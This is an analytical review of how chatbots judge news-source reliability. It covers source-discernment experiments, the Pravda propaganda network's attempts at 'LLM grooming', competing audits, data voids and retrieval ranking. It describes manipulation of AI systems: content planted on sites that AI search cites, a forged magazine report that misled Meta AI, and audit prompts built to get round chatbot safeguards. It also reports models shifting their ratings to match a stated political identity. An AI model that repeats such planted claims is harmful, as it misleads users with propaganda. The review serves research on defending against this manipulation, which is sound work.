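A model can ignore reliability because it lacks information about which outlets are reliable or because it doesn't use the information it has. To separate these failures, Ashkinaze and colleagues prompted models to rate the outlet from 0 to 1 before answering again, and to move their answers further for reliable outlets. The models' ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the expert composite, so the models had some information about the outlets' reputations.

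With this prompt, source discernment was 0.089, well above the overall figure of 0.03 but still low. The models' updates followed their own ratings much more closely, with a correlation of 0.46. Discernment was therefore low both because the ratings were only moderately accurate and because the models only partly acted on them. The 0.46 may overstate how much the ratings influenced the updates, because the models saw each claim before rating its outlet, and an absurd claim could have lowered both the rating and the update.

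Other prompts involved trade-offs. Telling a model to treat the task as Bayesian updating improved source discernment, but the model then changed its answers too much and gave up more correct ones. Asking it to first consider whether its original answer was correct helped it keep correct answers. Step-by-step reasoning improved two of the measures related to truth. Ashkinaze and colleagues recommend adding such instructions to retrieval systems because they require few resources, but none brought source discernment close to a high level.

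Models give similar results when they rate outlets without any claim attached. In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (2023, revised 2025), Yang and Menczer asked nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B, to rate 7,523 news sites by web address alone. On the 3,077 sites that all nine rated, the average rank correlation was 0.79 between two models but only 0.50 between a model and expert ratings.

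The models agreed with each other far more than with the experts, even though they came from three different companies. They probably learned similar reputations from similar web text. If so, their ratings have some source dependence, and their agreement about an outlet is weaker evidence than it looks.

Larger models more often declined to rate a site, particularly an obscure one, because they lacked information. Smaller models were more likely to guess. Five of the nine confused the American Lyme Disease Foundation's website with the Animal Legal Defense Fund's, which has the same initials. Khan and colleagues found a related weakness in GPT-4.1 Nano, which preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its full name but only 53% under its X handle.

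Among the sites that the models did rate, Yang and Menczer found no clear link between a site's popularity and how closely the models' ratings matched the experts'. The match can be close for very famous names. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 between a vision-language model's ranking of news brands and Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, but it covered only eight brands, and the plausible range for the correlation is 0.26 to 1.

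Yang and Menczer also found that all nine models favoured liberal outlets in their ratings by default, and that telling a model to identify as a Democrat or a Republican shifted its ratings towards outlets on that side. A system that used these ratings to weigh sources could therefore change its answers if a user gave the model a different political identity.

### Newer models with an explicit track record

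None of the Learn2Discern models is recent by late 2026 standards. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested 13 mostly newer models in October. It used invented sources with stated track records instead of real outlets. In each scenario, two sources disagree about a fact, such as where an object is, and one of them has been right more often in the past. The researchers asked the model which source had the better record and, in a separate conversation, which account it supported. Then they swapped the two records and left everything else the same.

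The effect of the swap is the change in how often the model supports a given account. A model that always follows the better record scores 100 percentage points, and one that ignores the records scores 0. The table gives results for 300 scenarios.

| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of swapping records |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 88 points |
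| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 99.5% | 0 points |

All six models could identify the more reliable source, but only some acted on it. Whether the evidence was independent shifted GPT-5.4's choices by 70 points, but GPT-6 Sol's by less than one point. In two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters, adding a principle for weighing evidence to an organised record of the facts raised the effect of track records by 39 and 47 points. These gains were much larger than those Learn2Discern obtained by prompting, perhaps because the models no longer had to recall each source's reliability.

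Shapira and colleagues found a similar response to stated reliability in two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) and two Claude models (Sonnet 5 and Opus 5). They took exam questions that a model had answered correctly and added a source that supported a wrong answer. The models adopted the wrong answer more often when the prompt gave the source a better record on earlier questions.

The models differed greatly in how often they adopted the answer of an apparently trustworthy source. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 98% of the time and Claude Opus 5 only 27%, on a mix of questions they had initially got right and wrong. Instructions meant to stop models from deferring to users also made them less likely to follow good sources, so a developer who uses such instructions to protect a model from bad claims may also make it reject corrections.

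Both experiments put the evidence of reliability in the prompt, as a track record or a description such as "expert". A search result from a real news site usually has only a name and an address, so the model has to judge the site's reliability from memory. GPT-6 Sol's perfect score therefore shows that a model can consistently use a record it is given, but not that it can identify which news outlets are reliable.

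## The Pravda network and the ranking of pages that chatbots read

The experiments on named sources gave models their evidence directly. In ordinary use, a search system chooses which pages a model reads, and the model can't favour a reliable page it never receives. The best-known dispute about this choice concerns Pravda, a network of websites that republishes pro-Russian claims in huge quantities and has very few human readers. Researchers disagree about how often its claims appear in chatbots' answers and why they appear.

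### From question to passages

A chatbot with web search first rewrites the user's question as one or more search queries. It then searches an index of the web for pages that share unusual words with a query or that software rates as similar in meaning. A reranker scores these pages more carefully, mainly for relevance and sometimes also for authority or freshness. The system cuts the best pages into passages and adds a few of those passages to the model's input.

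A simple reranker might score a page as *r* + *wa*, where *r* is the page's relevance to the question, *a* is the authority of its site, and *w* is the weight the developer gives to authority. Suppose a user asks about a false claim from a war, and the index returns three pages. The relevance and authority figures are invented.

| Page | Relevance | Authority | Score, *w* = 0 | Score, *w* = 0.5 | Score, *w* = 1 |
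|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False article about the claim | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| News agency's fact-check of the claim | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 1.25 | 1.70 |
| News agency's general report on the war | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 1.20 |

The fact-check ranks first when *w* is above 0.125. If nobody has written a fact-check, the false article stays first until *w* is above 0.75, and the general report that then replaces it doesn't answer the question. A topic with few reputable pages is called a data void. A moderate preference for authority makes little difference there, because no authoritative page is relevant enough to benefit.

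A new claim can create a temporary void because fact-checkers need time to respond. Walter and Muros (2025) write in *Fact check*, an article for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, that chatbots are more likely to fail on false reports that are new and spreading fast.

Companies have disclosed only parts of this process. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), Microsoft said that its AI services base their responses on search results, and Google said that AI Overviews can run several related searches and combine what they find. Southern (2026) reported in June, in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, that Google's spam policies now also cover attempts to manipulate AI answers. OpenAI pointed NPR to its Model Spec, a published set of rules for its models, under which the assistant should focus on evidence from reliable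 sources. That rule covers how a model uses pages, not how a search system ranks them. In these disclosures, the companies don't say how much weight they give to authority or freshness, how many passages reach the model, or which sites they block.

A chatbot may visit pages that it doesn't cite, so *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) warns against treating the cited sources as a complete record of what the chatbot retrieved.

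### Millions of articles and few readers

The French government agency Viginum identified the Pravda network in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat. Viginum linked it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea, and the European Union sanctioned TigerWeb and its founder in July 2025. The network kept publishing, and in November 2026 Nelly P., writing for the research company CheckFirst, counted more than 15 million articles on 88 sites in 47 languages (*Introducing our new Pravda network dataset*, 2026). The sites copy posts from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin channels on the messaging app Telegram, and official websites, and produce no original content.

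Hardly anybody seems to read the Pravda network's sites. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) reports that two of the English-language sites each had about 1,000 visitors a month, compared with 14.4 million for the Russian state broadcaster RT. The network's accounts on X had an average of 23 followers. The sites still make their claims look popular by repeating them.

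NewsGuard and the non-profit American Sunlight Project suspect that the Pravda network's intended audience is software. They use the term "LLM grooming" for publishing propaganda so that language models will learn it in training or find it through search. As evidence of intent, NewsGuard quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist based in Moscow, who told a meeting there in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". Dougan may have been boasting, and he was describing a strategy rather than a measured result.

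Volume could help the network in two ways. More articles in more languages make it likelier that one closely matches a user's question, and several copies can each take a place in the model's input. Earlier experiments on repeated evidence suggest that the second effect could be large. But it is unclear how many articles support each false claim. In NewsGuard's *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian ‘Infection’* (2025), the company's co-chief executive put the average at about 18,000 per claim. The same page gives totals of 3.6 million articles a year and 207 false claims, and dividing the first by the second gives about 17,400. If the average was calculated this way, it counts every article on the network as being about one of those claims.

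The network can also gain standing when better-regarded sites link to it. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found Wikipedia articles in many languages that link to the network's sites. A ranking system that counts such links would give the network some of Wikipedia's authority.

### Two audits with very different results

In March 2025, NewsGuard published its audit of ten chatbots, including ChatGPT-4o, Gemini, Claude, Copilot and Perplexity. NewsGuard chose 15 false claims that the network had spread and asked each chatbot about each claim in three ways: a neutral question, a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and a "malign" prompt that tried to make the chatbot produce misinformation. The malign prompts sometimes included instructions for getting round the chatbot's safeguards. Of the 450 answers, 33.6% repeated the claim, 48.2%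 debunked it and 18.2% did neither. All ten chatbots repeated at least one claim. Eight of them cite sources, and seven of those eight linked to Pravda articles.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2 on 22 April 2025 for *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. They gave each chatbot the same 13 prompts eight times, four times in Manchester and four in Bern. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim.

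| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Prompts | 15 claims, each in a neutral, a leading and a malign version | 5 prompts from NewsGuard, 3 on widely debunked claims, 5 on details found only in Pravda stories |
| What counts as a failure | Repeating the claim, even with a caveat urging caution | Confirming the claim |
| Failures | 33.6% | 5% |
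| Answers with links to Pravda | 12% | 8% |

The two audits found Pravda links at fairly similar rates but differed more in how many answers they counted as failures. Much of that difference comes from the malign prompts. NewsGuard told Walter and Muros that neutral and leading prompts had produced wrong answers in around 16% of all cases. If that means 16% of all 450 answers, the chatbots failed on 24% of neutral and leading prompts and 53% of malign ones. If it means 16% of the neutral and leading prompts alone, they failed on 69% of malign ones. Either way, malign prompts produced more than half of the failures. These prompts show what a propagandist could get a chatbot to write rather than what a curious reader would see.

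The wording of the questions probably contributed too. When NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", six of the ten chatbots repeated the false story that Ukraine's president had blocked Donald Trump's social network, which had never been available in Ukraine. Alyukov and colleagues instead asked whether he had banned it, and none of the answers linked to Pravda, according to *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*, an appendix to their study. A "why" question can carry its false premise into the search query, where it matches pages that make the same assumption.

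The chatbots may also have done better in the second audit because it came later. By late April, NewsGuard's report had drawn attention to these claims, and searches could turn up rebuttals that had not existed in February. A University of Technology Sydney article (UTS, 2025) describes putting two of NewsGuard's questions to ChatGPT and Copilot that autumn. Both chatbots called the claims false and linked to fact-checkers.

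Alyukov and colleagues criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, for using obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters, and for treating claims that a chatbot had flagged as disinformation as if it had repeated them. The first criticism is fair, since nobody can rerun an audit without the prompts. The second is only partly right, because only a third of the prompts were malign. The third is also partly right. Under NewsGuard's published rules, an answer that identifies the claim as misinformation counts as a debunk, but one that repeats the claim and only urges caution counts as misinformation.

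The Harvard study has its own weaknesses. Its 416 answers came from only 13 prompts, and most of the chatbots gave nearly the same verdict each time, so the repetitions add little evidence. Five of the prompts came from a list that had just received wide publicity. The 5% rate is an average over a small mix of easy and hard questions.

### Data voids or grooming

Alyukov and colleagues base their main argument on the 34 answers that linked to Pravda. They reasoned that if the network had successfully groomed chatbots, its links should appear in answers to all kinds of questions. Instead, 14 came from NewsGuard's specific prompts and 20 from the researchers' own prompts about details that only Pravda stories covered, such as alleged biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. Prompts about the widely debunked claims produced none. The researchers concluded that chatbots cite the network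 because nothing better is available.

Only four of the 34 answers that linked to the Pravda network used it to support a false claim. About 20 of the others warned that the claims were unverified or connected them with disinformation, and about ten treated Pravda as one side in "conflicting reports". Nearly all the links came from Copilot, but Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 answers that supported false claims. Seventeen of those 21 answers didn't link to the network, so the data-void argument explains where Pravda links appeared better than why chatbots gave false answers.

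NewsGuard also accepts the idea of data voids. Its other co-chief executive, Crovitz, had already blamed them for chatbots' errors in *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*. In June 2025, before the Harvard study appeared, NewsGuard's McKenzie Sadeghi argued on the legal site Lawfare that propagandists groom AI systems by exploiting these voids, spreading a story across many fringe outlets until the systems pick it up.

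Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target voids, but argue that a network doing so would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas Pravda copies pro-Kremlin material indiscriminately, including stories that Western media cover well. This is reasonable evidence about the network's strategy, but it doesn't settle what caused the links, because a site that republishes everything will fill some voids even if nobody planned it.

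Other Russian operations are more clearly deliberate. A Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg investigation, InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026), describes leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under Western sanctions. The company planned to influence search engines and chatbots with sites that looked like Wikipedia, including a project for Germany with about 200,000 pages. A hosting company blocked at least three of the sites. The documents are good evidence of what the company intended, but not that it succeeded, and Alyukov and colleagues point out that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

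Neither 2025 audit separated training from retrieval. When an answer links to a Pravda article published a few weeks earlier, search must have contributed, because the model's training had already ended. An answer with no link could come from training or search. A benchmark from the Institute of the Estonian Language isolates training better, because it tested 60 models on Russian propaganda without web search. Claude models came first and Mistral's were in the bottom third, according to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?*. A Claude model also graded the answers, though disinformation experts validated its grading.

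### Audits in 2026

NPR and NewsGuard ran a broader test in July 2026. They took 15 recent false claims from Russia, China and Iran, and wrote one neutral and one leading question about each, with no malign prompts. On average, six chatbots debunked the claims about three quarters of the time. NPR also checked four ordinary search engines. It counted a page of search results as a failure if every relevant link repeated the falsehood, and an AI answer as a failure if it did not challenge the claim at all. Chatbots failed less often than search engines, but the AI summaries at the top of search results failed more. Google's summaries debunked most claims and Bing's did not.

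Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the supposed failures gave people useful context and links. DuckDuckGo made a similar criticism and said it continuously fixes answers that users flag. After NPR shared the failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped producing summaries for them. That change fixed the tested queries but doesn't show how Bing would handle new ones.

Results are less favourable in tests that focus on material from a single operation. The British think tank Demos chose 50 claims from articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights organisation founded in 2021 by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group. It tested five models on these claims in English, French and German. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reported for Euronews, in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, that 16.6% of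 answers endorsed the claims or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the topic without mentioning that the source was under sanctions, and 52% rejected or debunked the claims.

Miller, who co-authored the study, gives a total of 3,000 answers in *AI Manipulation* (2026). He adds that the operation's material reached the answers through 437 different links. These links were not independent sources, because they came from a group of sites designed to make one source look like many.

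OpenAI replied that the version Demos had tested, GPT-4.1 Mini, was retired and had been available only to developers, not in ChatGPT. Mistral also distinguished the raw model from its finished product. These are fair objections to using the figures to measure what the public sees, but businesses build their own products on such models.

The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) is the closest test of the data-void explanation. Researchers looked for topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream media ignored, then questioned Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about them. Each model gave 128 answers about contested or false claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral in 71%.

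These figures aren't directly comparable with the Harvard study's 5%, because they count an answer as repeating a claim even if it only reports that someone made it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all their answers. Those shares are still far above 5%. The data-void explanation also predicts the contrast with NPR's result, although GDI tested different models and products.

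One question was whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a Ukrainian village, which GDI says it had not. Mistral's answers varied over eight attempts. It once answered "Yes", citing Russia's Ministry of Defence without a caveat, and at the other extreme said there was no evidence for the claim. Claude attributed the claim to the ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation. A system that favoured sources with high official standing, such as a government ministry, would have favoured this false claim.

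### A forged report from *Le Point*

In one clear example from NPR's test, planted material changed a chatbot's answer. NPR asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers who received medical treatment in France had stayed there illegally, and it replied that the claim came from a 2025 report by the French magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had published no such report. Somebody had made a video imitating *Le Point*, and Russian state media and a network of pro-Russian websites had spread it.

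Meta AI warned that it could find no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph and at the end. NPR did not count this as a successful debunk. Meta said it builds protections into every stage, from filtering training data to safety training, and that the work "will never be done".

The forgery worked by using *Le Point*'s reputation. Even a model that always followed the more reliable outlet would fail here if it judged the claim by the magazine's name and did not check the magazine's own site.

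A single answer can't show how often this happens, but *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) provides more systematic evidence. The researchers placed their own content on sites that AI search tools often cite, and found that it could appear in both the citations and the text of the answers.

### What AI search tools cite

The same study examined ten AI search platforms and found that their citations were concentrated on a limited number of sites. Many of these sites were publishing platforms where anyone with an ordinary account can post. A ranking system that scores whole sites gives each post the platform's score, as Common Crawl does with blogs on WordPress.com.

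AI search relies heavily on relatively few sources, as ordinary search engines did before it. *From Prompt to Recommendation* cites an analysis of more than 366,000 citations from OpenAI, Perplexity and Google systems, which found similar concentration at all three companies, though each company's systems cited different sources most often. Another audit put 712 real queries to four chatbots and found that they cited one group of sites repeatedly and a long tail of others rarely. Earlier research reviewed in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) found that ordinary search engines also concentrated on a small number of popular news outlets and showed few low-credibility ones.

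AI search therefore still relies heavily on a small set of sources, but they often differ from those favoured by conventional search. Grossman and colleagues found little overlap between the sources used by Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini, and slightly more low-rated sources in Gemini. NPR found that AI answers and search results linked to state-controlled or state-aligned media at mostly similar rates.

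How often chatbots cite state media depends heavily on the questions. Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact check* reports that about 15% of all answers, and 35% of those on foreign policy, cited at least one foreign state-controlled outlet. For questions about global conflicts, AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a figure of 57% from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a US think tank that counted state-aligned sources.

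These percentages measure how often answers cite such sources, not how often the answers are wrong. An answer may cite a ministry only to report its position. In one of Forum AI's examples, Claude cited China's *Global Times* on the form of government of the United States, though it could easily have stated this fact correctly without that source. But the sources may matter in harder cases. NPR found state-aligned sources more often in answers where Claude failed to debunk a claim than in answers where it succeeded. This could mean that the sources misled Claude, or that both the sources and the failures were more common on poorly covered topics.

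### Strict ranking and small sources

Blocking known propaganda sites is the most limited remedy. GDI gave Claude an exclusion list of 191 sites and compared 34 matched answers with and without it. Without the list, 30 answers drew on search results that included those sites, and with it only one did. But ten answers agreed with the false claim in one condition and 13 in the other, too few to show an effect. The claims presumably reached Claude by other routes. In 2025, for example, Copilot began citing the Pravda network's posts on VK, a Russian social network, after it stopped quoting Pravda's sites, according to the technology site The Decoder.

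NewsGuard tried the opposite approach and admitted only publishers with acceptable ratings. It used its ratings of 35,000 publishers and also gave the model its debunks of known false claims. On 30 prompts about Russian falsehoods, the ten leading chatbots repeated the claim 20% of the time, and the model with these safeguards never did. The test provides little evidence about new falsehoods, because the model received a prepared rebuttal whenever a prompt matched a claim in the database. NewsGuard also sells both datasets.

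Still, an approved list would keep out almost any newly created site, and in a data void that may leave the model with nothing to repeat. But it would also exclude accurate sites that nobody has rated. In the scoring example, a local historian's page with a relevance of 0.9 and an authority of 0.1 gets the same score as the false article, so no value of *w* can separate them. Knowledge-Based Trust found many accurate sites with few links. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR about conspiracy theories for which the only debunk was in Turkish. The chatbot found and summarised it for him, which it could not have done if its search system had admitted only well-known English-language outlets.

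How strictly a search system should exclude low-authority pages depends on how often those pages are correct. Suppose that only low-authority pages answer a set of 100 questions, that they are right on 80 of them, and that the model repeats whatever it finds. A strict cutoff prevents 20 false answers and loses 80 true ones, so it is worthwhile only if a false answer does more than four times as much harm as a true one does good. If the pages are right on only 20 questions, the harm need only be more than a quarter of the good. Pages about local history may be close to the first case and wartime claims closer to the second. A search system could apply a strict cutoff only to contested news, but it would need to recognise that a question about who controls Volnoye is contested news.
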